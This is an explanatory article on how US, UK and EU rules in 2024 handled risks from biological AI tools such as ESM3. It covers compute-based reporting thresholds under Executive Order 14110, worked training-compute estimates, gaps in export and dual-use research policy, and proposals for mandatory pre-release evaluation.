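# How the US, UK and EU Addressed Risks from Biological AI Tools in 2024

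## Biological AI tools and why rules for chatbots fit them poorly

Biological AI tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as gene and protein sequences. Scientists use them to predict protein shapes, look for new medicines and make sense of genomes. Most pose little danger, but some might help a person build a worse pathogen than any that exists now. In 2024 the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were all setting up their first rules and institutions for powerful AI. They had mostly chatbots in mind, meaning large general-purpose models from a handful of technology companies. Biological tools are usually smaller and cheaper, and they come from universities and start-ups as well as big firms, so much of what governments planned for chatbots fits them poorly.

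### What goes in and what comes out

A biological AI tool takes in biological data, such as a protein's amino acid sequence, and returns a prediction or a design, whereas a chatbot takes in and returns text. Halstead also counts platforms that automate laboratory experiments as biological tools in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a post published by the Centre for the Governance of AI in August 2024. Other writers use "biological design tools" or "biological AI models" to mean roughly the same thing.

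Structure prediction is the most familiar task. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. In a small demonstration included in the code published with Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, the user supplies the sequence of carbonic anhydrase II, an ordinary human enzyme, and a model called ESMFold2 predicts its structure.

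Protein design works the other way, from a desired property to a new sequence. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, gave their model ESM3 a few structural details from the core of green fluorescent protein, which biologists use to make parts of cells glow. The developer EvolutionaryScale reports in its announcement, *ESM3*, that the team tested 96 of the model's suggestions in the laboratory and found a dim one unlike anything in nature. The team had the model continue from that protein, and a second batch of 96 contained a bright one. Its sequence is only 58% identical to that of the nearest known fluorescent protein.

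Genome models work on DNA. One of them, Evo 2, predicts what a change in the DNA will do, which might help a geneticist judge whether a patient's rare mutation matters. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) lists Evo 2 among recent advances.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a count of 1,107 biological AI tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

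### Two different worries

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguished two concerns that public debate tends to conflate. Chatbots may help more people attempt an attack, because they explain and troubleshoot for untrained users. With biological tools, the concern is that an expert could design something more harmful than known agents, which may increase the damage the worst attacks could do.

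Chatbots and biological tools therefore raise concerns about different users. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) expected misuse of biological tools to come first from well-resourced and technically competent groups, such as state weapons programmes. Halstead adds that thousands of people can already make viruses without AI, so the important question is how much a given tool increases the existing risk.

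How much AI adds to biological risk is disputed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published research and found it young, often speculative and weak in method. It concluded that neither the chatbots nor the biological tools of the time posed an immediate risk. Its evidence on chatbots included experiments. In one, researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, had 45 people plan a hypothetical attack, some with the internet alone and some with a chatbot as well. The chatbot groups did not score significantly higher.

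There was less evidence on biological tools, and the argument rested mainly on how brittle they were. Structures predicted by AlphaFold, the best-known model of this kind, were less useful for drug design than structures measured in the laboratory. Peppin and colleagues also stressed that an attacker must form the intention, design an agent, make it, test it and release it, so help with the design still leaves the other steps.

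Others expect real uplift, the field's word for added ability to cause harm. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, divide the chain into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They call this judgement subjective, and no experiment supports it. Their reply to the chain argument is stronger. If an attack succeeds only when every step succeeds, its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities, so a tool that makes several steps more likely to succeed raises the overall probability even if it completes none of them alone. This holds unless a remaining step is nearly impossible for the attacker. The two camps therefore disagree largely about how hard the laboratory work is for different attackers, which studies of AI models alone cannot settle.

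Newer evidence has weakened parts of the sceptical case, but it does not measure the risk. In May 2026 Biohub (2026) announced that researchers had used ESMFold2 to design small proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology, and that between 36% and 88% of the compact designs worked in the laboratory. At least for this benign task, designs from such models now work much better in the laboratory than the 2024 literature suggested. In August 2026 Pappas reported in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that research on AI-designed biology was outpacing regulation. For chatbots, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which general-purpose models without safeguards gave substantially more help than the internet alone with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon.

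However, *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse dangerous requests, notes an important gap between what models know on benchmarks and what people can do in a laboratory. Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) also addresses the gap between such tests and an estimate of real-world risk. Some of the evidence is also old. At a roundtable of more than 50 experts in June 2025, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), one participant observed that the research then shaping policy was published in 2024 and used models from 2022. The same complaint applies to the chatbot experiments that Peppin and colleagues relied on. The Federation advises against overconfidence in either direction, and for biological tools in particular, it is hard to see what evidence would justify more confidence. Peppin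 and colleagues wanted researchers and policymakers to focus more on specialised biological models and less on general-purpose ones.

### When a chatbot operates the tool

Sandbrink's division between the two concerns depends on novices being unable to use biological tools, which was mostly the case in 2024. Halstead named scientific knowledge and programming skill as the barriers, and thought that general-purpose AI might one day remove them but was not yet mature enough.

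By 2026 that had begun to change. An AI agent is a general-purpose model that can plan a task, run other software and act on the results. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, a human user of a biological tool ordinarily has to choose the right one, prepare its inputs, write scripts, interpret technical output and connect several tools together. An agent can take over some of this. The Forum cites a June 2026 RAND assessment which found that agents could already carry out initial tasks of selecting and operating biological tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that agents make specialised tools more accessible to less skilled users, who can give instructions in plain language.

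The Forum calls its findings preliminary, and an agent that runs a design program has not made anything physical. But combining agents with biological tools could let more people use the tools and make the worst possible harm more severe. It also complicates regulation, because a tester who examines each separately may miss what they can do together.

### Training compute, worked for ESM3

The rules for chatbots lean heavily on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common estimate is:

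training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are small units of training data. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust that parameter.

ESM3 is a good test, because Hayes and colleagues published the figures for each size of the model, including two training runs for the smallest:

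| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimate from the formula (FLOP) | Published figure (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion (shorter run) | about 80 billion | 6.7 × 10^20 | 6.72 × 10^20 |
| 1.4 billion (longer run) | about 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | 2.7 × 10^21 |
| 7.7 billion | about 550 billion | 2.5 × 10^22 | 2.47 × 10^22 |
| 98.5 billion | about 1.8 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.07 × 10^24 |

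The formula uses the total number of tokens processed in training, including repeats. The paper's headline figure of 771 billion counts only unique tokens, and the largest model went through some of its data more than once. Using 771 billion gives 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for that model, less than half the true figure.

Qureshi and colleagues make a different mistake. They attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version, but that figure is for the largest. Even if the smallest version had trained on all 771 billion tokens, the formula would give about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The published figure for its longer run is about 400 times lower than theirs. The mistake matters because they use the number in an argument about EU law.

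Access to ESM3 also varies by size. Anyone can download the weights of a 1.4-billion-parameter version, which the developers trained on filtered data. The two larger versions run only on the developer's servers, behind safety filters. Biohub, a non-profit that Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg started, has recruited the team from EvolutionaryScale, the company that built ESM3 (Rosetta Commons, *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution*, 2026), and now runs the online service too. Only the largest version exceeds 10^23 FLOP, the threshold above which a 2023 US order asked for reports on biological sequence models. The downloadable version, which people can copy and modify freely, is below that threshold by a factor of at least 37.

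### Four difficulties for regulators

Halstead argues that the usual proposals for chatbots (voluntary commitments by large companies, adversarial testing, compute thresholds) rely on assumptions about developers and models that are false for biological tools.

Only a few firms can afford to train a leading chatbot, so a government can bring them all together. By contrast, Moulange and colleagues estimated that RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-structure model, took at most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP to train, or about $10,000 of rented computing. GPT-4 was then reported to have cost about $63 million. Because so many groups in so many countries can build such biological tools, far more people have to follow a voluntary norm for it to work. A binding rule is also harder to enforce, and developers who dislike it may move to another country.

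Biological tools are also harder to test. Companies "red-team" chatbots by trying to draw out dangerous answers before users do. Testers mostly check whether the model will give a novice information that experts already have. Red-teaming a biological tool could mean asking it for something dangerous that nobody knows yet, and checking the answer could mean making the dangerous thing in a laboratory. Halstead thinks this is too risky and costly to require routinely. He recommends that governments start by regularly reviewing the published literature for signs of dangerous capabilities in tools already released, and that they keep the results private.

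Biologists have a culture of sharing code and models so that others can check and extend their work, and Halstead found that the vast majority of leading biological tools were open to download. Users who have a model's weights can often remove its safeguards, and few of these tools have any. Two years later, biological models were still typically open-weight and were easier to train, share and modify than large language models, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

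The last difficulty is that compute is a weaker guide to risk for biological tools than for chatbots. More compute reliably makes chatbots more capable, so a compute threshold picks out the models most worth watching. Something similar holds within a single family of biological tools, and the larger versions of ESM3 solved harder design problems. Across families the link is much looser, because a small model built for one narrow task may be more dangerous than a large one built for many harmless tasks. Later models also do not have to be bigger. ESMC, the protein model underneath ESMFold2, has 6 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as the largest ESM3. Halstead treats the value of compute as an open question, which seems right, but it means regulators have no simple number for singling out high-risk tools.

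### The law as it stood in August 2024

The US, the UK and the EU's member states all make it a crime to develop or possess biological weapons. These laws punish people who make a weapon or knowingly help to make one, but they place no duty on the maker of a tool that someone else might misuse.

Halstead found few rules aimed at the tools themselves. In the US, no regulation required developers of biological tools to assess their tools' risks, or to withhold a tool that seemed too dangerous. The only rule was a reporting requirement for the largest biological sequence models. In his main text he suggests that it applied to perhaps one existing model, but in his appendix he names three. The UK had no regulatory requirements for biological tools, not even for reporting, though its new AI Safety Institute supported some work on them. The EU had just passed a wide-ranging AI Act, but Halstead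 concluded that it did not cover biological tools. This is the least certain of his three findings, because he also thought it unclear whether the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model could include the broadest biological tools, and he expected the Act to cover future models that combine a chatbot with a biological tool.

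## The 2023 US order on reporting large biological models

The only US rule for biological tools that Halstead found was in *Executive Order 14110*, a long directive on AI that President Biden issued on 30 October 2023. An executive order tells federal departments how to use powers that the law already gives them or the president. Most of this one covered other matters, such as workers, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The reporting requirement was in section 4.2, where one clause specifically covered models trained on biological sequences.

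### What section 4.2 required

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the president make sure American industry can supply the national defence. The law lets the president demand information and reports, including for studies of what an industry can do. The president has delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security uses it to run mandatory surveys.

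In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the bureau explained how AI fits under a defence law. Makers of military vehicles, intelligence equipment and security software are building AI into their products, so the government needs to know which models American companies are developing, how reliable they are and whether an enemy could tamper with them. It also needs to prepare for adversaries who use AI to develop weapons, which is the only one of these reasons that applies readily to a protein model.

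Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or intended to. The order defined these as models with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts, which perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or would after easy modification. A company had to report:

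- its current and planned work on such models, and how it protected the training process from attack;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how it protected them;
- how the models performed in red-team tests, and what it had done to make them safer.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on a few named dangers, including whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop biological weapons. That wording suits chatbots better than biological tools, which raise more concern about misuse by experts than by novices.

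These duties only required companies to inform the government. The order set no safety standard for models, and developers did not need permission to release them. A company whose tests found something alarming could still release the model, as long as it told the government. If a company had run no tests, it had no results to report, at least until NIST's guidance arrived. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) summarises the duties in much the same way, but its introduction also states that the order required companies to carry out red-teaming and secure the weights, which the order's text does not support.

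A definition based on dangerous performance is hard to apply before anyone has tested the model. Section 4.2 therefore required Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting. Until Commerce did so, the order applied two thresholds, without giving a reason for either figure: 10^26 operations for any model, and 10^23 for a model trained "using primarily biological sequence data".

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, took the lower threshold for biological models to mean that they would get more oversight than general-purpose ones. The threshold was a thousand times lower, but biological models are also much smaller. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2024, found that no publicly known model reached the general-purpose threshold of 10^26 and that one appeared to reach the biological threshold.

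The biological threshold is also hard to reconcile with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Even billions of protein sequences are arguably not "broad" data. A model with 5 billion parameters would cross 10^23 FLOP after about 3.3 trillion tokens, but it would have too few parameters to meet the definition. However, the interim clause applies to "any model" above the thresholds, and the biological threshold would have had little purpose if it covered only models trained on broad data. The more natural reading is that compute and the type of data determined whether the reporting requirements covered a model until Commerce set its own conditions.

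### Whether a university had to report

Section 4.2 required reports on models only from "companies", but it required reports on large computing clusters from companies, individuals and "other organizations or entities". This difference suggests that a university did not have to report a model it trained, though it might have had to report its computing cluster. That would have been a large omission for biological tools. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, found in 2026 that universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models, although companies are much more prominent among the best-known ones.

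The Commerce Department's proposed rule defined "company" broadly, as any organised group of persons, whether or not it aims to make a profit. It gave academic institutions and research centres as examples, so a university lab would have counted. But this was only a proposal, and it appeared more than ten months after the order. In the spring of 2024, labs had only the order's word "companies" to help them judge whether it covered them.

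The order instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports, so a developer could also have argued that, on a strict reading, it had no duty to report until Commerce asked. Commerce began requiring reports on 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, with a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing potential dual-use foundation models. The Federal Register notice does not name the companies or indicate whether any of them made biological tools.

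### The models above the threshold

In early 2024 Maug, O'Gara and Besiroglu went through nearly a hundred biological sequence models to see which ones the order might affect. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, their report, identified one that was clearly above the threshold. This was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model from Tsinghua University and BioMap, a Chinese biotech company. It has 100 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on one trillion tokens. By the usual formula:

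6 × (100 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

That is six times the threshold. A rough check against the hardware suggests that the figure is plausible. The developers used 768 Nvidia A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023, or about 163 days. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 running at its peak for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so 768 of them could have performed at most about 3.4 × 10^24 in that time. Chips do not sustain their peak through a long training run, and 6 × 10^23 is about 18% of that maximum. The true figure may be higher, because the developers reported in July 2023 that training was continuing.

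When the first survey went out, it almost certainly could not cover the one biological model known to be above the threshold, because the model's developers were in China. Commerce's proposed rule covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law and anyone located in the United States, and it relied on a legal power meant for studying American industry. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold, including ESM2, a 15-billion-parameter protein model from Meta.

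ESM3, an American model released later in 2024, clearly met the order's reporting criteria. EvolutionaryScale trained the largest version with just over 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. The training data were primarily sequences, although ESM3 also learns from protein structures and functions. The developers describe adding hundreds of millions of data points, such as predicted structures, to a dataset of billions of proteins.

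It is harder to say whether the biological rule covered Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter language model for scientific work that Meta released in 2022. Halstead's appendix lists it as one of three models, along with xTrimoPGLM and ESM3, but Epoch AI had already concluded that it probably fell outside the rule. They do not disagree about the facts. Galactica took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, and its training data included UniProt and RefSeq, two large public databases of biological sequences, but most of the data was text. Epoch's reading is closer to the order's wording, because Halstead's list is based on compute alone, whereas the order also required the data to be primarily biological.

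| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Mostly biological sequences? | US developer? | Probably subject to reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | about 6 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| Galactica-120B | over 10^23 | No | Yes | No |
| ESM3, largest version | about 1.07 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ESM3, downloadable version | at most 2.7 × 10^21 | Yes | Yes | No |

Only one model passes every test, which agrees with the count in Halstead's main text.

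The word "sequence" also narrowed the scope. Epoch AI's 2026 database contains 1,196 models, nearly half of them for protein engineering or designing small molecules, such as drugs. Small-molecule design tools often learn from databases of chemical compounds. Such a model uses little or no biological sequence data, so developers would have had to report it only if its training reached 10^26 FLOP, however dangerous the molecules it could design.

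### The "primarily biological" gap

Galactica fell outside because of the word "primarily", and Epoch AI showed that a much more powerful model could do the same. The main public databases held about 7 billion distinct protein sequences in early 2024. Suppose that each has 200 amino acids on average, and that each amino acid is one token:

7 × 10^9 × 200 = 1.4 × 10^12 tokens

Training a language model with 10^25 FLOP typically uses around ten trillion tokens. If the developer added every known protein sequence, those sequences would still make up only about an eighth of the data. The data would not be primarily biological, so the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP would apply, and the model would be below it.

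On the same figures, if compute divides in proportion to tokens, the developer would use about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP on protein sequences alone. That is twelve times the biological threshold and slightly more than ESM3's entire training compute. A developer who used the same compute to train a separate protein model would have had to report that model.

The gap may not have mattered in practice. Epoch suggested that a mixed model might match or exceed the abilities of a smaller, purely biological one, but did not test this. A language model trained on every protein sequence might still be mediocre at designing proteins. Epoch also said the gap depended on one interpretation of the order, which never defined "primarily". Commerce had the power to change the technical conditions so that they counted the compute a developer used on biological data, regardless of the model's other training data.

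Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with further training on a smaller dataset, makes the word even harder to apply. One of Epoch's examples is a version of Meta's LLaMA language model that its developers fine-tuned on instructions about proteins. That model is small, but the same principle would apply to a large one. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the compute used in the original training run. A language model could therefore become a dedicated biological tool even though nearly all of its training was on text.

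In Epoch AI's 2026 database, 253 of the 1,196 models are fine-tuned versions of earlier ones, and Halstead notes that current protein models need fine-tuning for some of the tasks that matter most for risk. Heim and Koessler recommend leaving fine-tuning out of the compute count because it uses so little compute and developers repeat it so often. That simplification is sensible for chatbots, but it may leave out the step that matters for risk in a biological tool.

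### Compute as a trigger

Heim and Koessler make a good general case for compute thresholds. A developer can estimate a model's compute before training begins and calculate it easily afterwards, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. Tests of what a model can do are closer to the real concern, but they require a finished model and a lot of work. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small labs and applies to organisations that can afford the paperwork. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use thresholds only as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely, not which safeguards a model needs. The order's reporting requirement is consistent with that advice.

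Any particular compute threshold is arbitrary, but that is also a weak objection to setting one. LawAI, a legal research organisation, compares compute thresholds to speed limits, which governments set even though nothing special happens between 65 and 66 miles per hour.

But a speed limit makes sense because driving faster on a given road is more dangerous. Heim and Koessler were writing about general-purpose models, where compute is a better guide to risk than it is for biological tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind compute thresholds: that compute can be reliably measured or reported, that the threshold separates riskier models from safer ones, and that it will keep doing so. It describes all three as problematic. The second assumption looks weakest for biological tools.

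The third assumption has also held up poorly. In 2024 Epoch AI found that the compute used to train biological sequence models had grown 8- to 10-fold a year over the previous six years, about as fast as for language models. Because the full data were too scattered, Epoch AI excluded the smallest training runs before fitting the trend, using several cut-offs. The largest biological models would have passed 10^26 FLOP by about the end of 2025 if training compute had kept growing at that rate from xTrimoPGLM's level. Dozens of others would presumably have crossed 10^23 FLOP by then, making that threshold important even though it covered almost nobody in 2024.

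Halstead doubted that the growth could last. He estimated that the hardware for the largest training run would cost about $400 million in 2026 and $2.7 billion in 2027, a lot for a field that depends heavily on universities. He seems to have been right. Epoch AI's 2026 report puts the largest training runs with known compute at around 10^24 FLOP, roughly where ESM3 already was in 2024, though Epoch could find or estimate compute for only a small share of models. Epoch now thinks that the amount and quality of data limit biological models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for abilities that could aid misuse. If that is correct, a better dataset could produce a dangerous advance without the increase in compute that a threshold is meant to catch.

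The argument about sparing small labs is also weaker in biology. Halstead puts the hardware cost of training xTrimoPGLM at about $1 million. At that rate, a training run that just reached 10^23 FLOP would cost around $170,000, which a well-funded academic group could afford. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost around $170 million.

Reporting would also have been a real burden for a lab with a dozen researchers, though a minor one for a large technology company. The Commerce Department estimated that its proposed rule would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year, and thought that at most 15 companies were then above its thresholds. That averages more than 300 hours a year each, or about two months of one person's time.

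Even so, 10^23 operations was a reasonable starting threshold. It was simple, it identified the biological models trained with the most compute, and developers who crossed it only had to file a report. It would have been a mistake, though, to assume that the models above it were the dangerous ones.

### The Commerce rule and the revocation

The Commerce Department's proposed rule, published on 11 September 2024, would have replaced one-off surveys with a regular reporting system. Each quarter, anyone covered by the rule would notify the Bureau of Industry and Security of any training run above the threshold, including runs planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions, which would have to cover the same topics as the order.

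The proposed rule's operative text includes only the 10^26 threshold. The biological threshold appears in the introductory discussion, where the bureau says it will deal with models above 10^23 "in a separate survey". Commerce had therefore not abandoned the lower threshold, but it had left that threshold out of the regular reporting system and gave no date for the survey. A company with a protein model like ESM3 would have had no quarterly reporting duty under the proposal as written.

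The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to the copy summarised in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents.

It is unclear whether any developer of a biological tool reported under the order. The bureau treats survey answers as confidential business information, so a company could have complied without the public knowing. EvolutionaryScale, the obvious candidate, promised in its announcement of ESM3 to evaluate the risks of its models before release and to keep people in government informed, but it did not mention filing a report.

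President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. This ended the instruction to collect reports and both interim thresholds, and the order that the proposed rule was meant to carry out was no longer in force. The proposal had also cited the Defense Production Act as a separate source of authority, and the revocation did not affect that Act. Commerce could therefore still survey the industry, but it no longer had a presidential instruction to use this power on AI models. The revocation removed the only requirement for biological tools that Halstead had found in US law.

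*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the order still set an important precedent by showing that a government can run a reporting system based on compute. It adds that nobody has tested how accurate or complete such reports would be if developers had reason to hide something. The precedent is stronger for chatbots than for biological tools, because the survey of biological tools was still only a plan in September 2024. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order on voluntary review of new AI models. *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026) describes the review's purpose as assessing "advanced cyber capabilities".

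## Why no US rule required risk assessment or limits on release

The 2023 order contained the only US rule written specifically for biological tools. Other existing US rules on dangerous biology covered work with pathogens, federal research grants and exports of sensitive technology. In principle, any of them could have required developers to assess a model's risks or withhold it, but none did, mainly because a company can build a biological tool without handling a pathogen, taking a federal grant or exporting anything on a control list.

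### Pathogens and federal grants

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates the possession, use and transfer of certain organisms and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants, such as ricin and the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox. A company that trains a model on genetic sequences has only data, so the program's rules do not apply to it, even if its model can make detailed predictions about a listed virus. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, no other overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity carries enforceable penalties.

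Much of the remaining oversight works through research funding. In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, which covered two kinds of federally funded research. One was "dual-use research of concern", legitimate research whose results someone could easily misapply to cause serious harm. The other was research likely to produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, such as one that spreads more easily than the original.

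For both kinds, scientists and their institutions had to write a risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The funding agency had to approve the plan before the experiments could go ahead. The plan could also limit publication. An institution could withhold certain details, share the results only with selected people, or not share them at all. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal funding for the project and for its other life sciences research.

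This is close to what a regulator might want for biological tools, but the U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) states, "The scope of the Policy does not cover in silico research" (research done on a computer). For computational work, the guidance only encouraged researchers to do voluntarily what laboratory scientists had to do. In particular, it encouraged developers of models that could directly enable the design of an enhanced pandemic pathogen, or of a new biological agent or toxin, to assess how people might misuse the models, to take precautions, and to consider whether to publish in full, in part or not at all.

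In the policy, the US government also encouraged institutions to oversee such work, whoever funded it, and to consider whether it should be done at all. The policy's requirements did not apply to oversight that institutions added voluntarily. By May 2024, the government had therefore described both risk assessment and limits on release for biological tools without requiring either.

The guidance gives a partial reason, which is that best practices for computational work were still being developed. That is a good reason not to prescribe a particular test, but a weaker one for not requiring a written assessment, because laboratory scientists already had to assess experiments with uncertain results.

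Even if the policy had covered computational work, it would have bound nobody in 2024, because it did not take effect until 6 May 2025. It also "strongly encouraged" but did not require institutions without federal life sciences funding to adopt similar oversight, so a start-up funded entirely by investors would have had no duty under it.

### Export controls

The Commerce Control List covers goods, software and technical information that may need an export licence. A December 2023 notice in the Federal Register gives the entries for pathogens and toxins, most of which the US controls jointly with the Australia Group, 43 countries that try to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons.

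The export-control entry that comes closest to covering biological design tools dates from 2021. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Software Capable of Contributing to Biological Weapons Proliferation* describes it as covering software for machines that assemble and synthesise genetic material, if the software can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. The full title of the rule that added it, BIS's *Commerce Control List* (2021), refers to software for "biological equipment". The entry does not obviously cover a model that suggests a protein sequence but does not operate a machine.

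*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen et al., 2026) reviews 14 US policies and laws and concludes that the list does not clearly include AI model weights or general protein-design software. The paper was written at a hackathon and not checked by lawyers, but its conclusion fits the wording of the 2021 entry.

Two rules in January 2025 came closer. One put new export controls on certain laboratory instruments, including machines that sort and measure cells. WilmerHale's *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (2025) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, was worried about the instruments being used alongside AI and biological design tools. BIS's announcement described them as well suited to producing large, detailed biological datasets. Exporters now need a licence to send them to most countries,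 and BIS presumes it will refuse one for some of those countries. The rule covers the instruments and related technical information, but not the models trained on the data the instruments produce. If Epoch AI is right that data limits biological models more than compute does, controlling the instruments makes sense, but the rule does not require American developers to assess their models.

The other rule controlled model weights but, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, applied only to the most advanced models with closed weights, starting at 10^26 training operations. The largest version of ESM3 was trained with about 1/93 of that. The many biological tools with open weights would have been exempt at any size. The rule also had little effect because, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New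 Guidance*, the Commerce Department told its enforcement staff not to apply it.

Export law might still apply to what a model produces. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that exporting non-public information about producing a listed pathogen can require a licence, and that showing it to a foreign national counts as an export even within the US. A developer might therefore be responsible if a public model gave controlled information to a foreign user. This is a reason to test the model before release, but no export rule requires it. The rules also exclude published information, so they probably don't cover most openly released biological tools, although a model might generate information that no one has published.

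The same rules can make testing harder. Many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, and getting permission to share controlled information with them can take a month or more, but AI companies try to finish their tests within weeks. In October 2025 OpenAI complained to the White House about "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing", including export controls. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel want the government to publish guidance and create narrow exemptions for genuine safety tests. They were writing about chatbots, but anyone testing a biological tool with a foreign colleague could have the same problem.

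### A request for comments and two California bills

On 4 October 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, asked the public for advice on the safety of chemical and biological models. NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) covers far more than the reporting requirement did, including systems that run laboratory experiments by themselves and tools for designing small molecules, which the order's 10^23 threshold mostly left out.

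The institute asked what methods existed for judging whether a model was dangerous, and whether one method could work for different kinds of model. It asked which datasets could make a model more harmful through further training. It also asked about the risks of connecting several models together, or of connecting a chatbot to a biological tool. Anyone could reply by 3 December, but replies were voluntary, and the institute said only that they might inform its approach. It would have been hard to write a binding test while these basic questions were open.

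California came closer to limiting releases, though only for much larger models. The state legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training such a model, and they could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including through biological weapons.

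A year later Newsom signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents. As Manlangit and colleagues note, the law is not specific to biosecurity and does not directly address protein-design models. No publicly known biological tool is close to the compute threshold, and few of the universities and start-ups that build such tools would meet the revenue test. The law could still matter when a large company's chatbot operates a biological tool, because the company must consider the chatbot's contribution to catastrophic risk.

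### A proposal for mandatory evaluation

In August 2024 Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, mostly health-security and medical researchers, proposed the kind of law that the US lacked. Their *Science* article, *AI and biosecurity*, called on Congress to give a federal agency power over a small class of advanced biological models.

Two kinds of model would be in this class:

- models trained with very large amounts of compute, for example more than 10^26 operations, on very large quantities of biological sequence or structure data;
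- models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that is not widely available, such as new data connecting the genes of viruses to their ability to cause a pandemic.

Before release, each of these models would undergo an independent evaluation of whether it could contribute substantially to a major epidemic or pandemic. The agency would design the tests with the AI Safety Institute. If the results were worrying, the agency could impose safety measures, such as limiting who could use the model or keeping it on the developer's servers. The rules would apply to private companies as well as scientists with federal grants.

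Many developers had already promised to evaluate their own models. Bloomfield and colleagues welcomed this but thought it was not enough, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, developers often know little about biosecurity, and there was no standard way to assess the risks. They also pointed out that society does not depend on scientists' promises alone to protect human research subjects or to keep live Ebola virus safe.

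The weakest part of the proposal is the figure of 10^26. It comes from the 2023 order, but that order set a threshold of 10^23 for biological models. No biological model known in 2024 came near 10^26, so at first only the second criterion could have covered any model. This may not have bothered the authors, who did not expect current models to pose substantial risks and wanted a system in place before more capable ones arrived.

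By December, some of them had moved to a lower threshold. *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, where several of them worked, recommended closer scrutiny of three groups of models: those whose developers claim worrying capabilities, those trained on highly sensitive data, and those trained with more than 10^23 operations. The third group would have included the largest version of ESM3. The centre also said governments should revise the threshold regularly.

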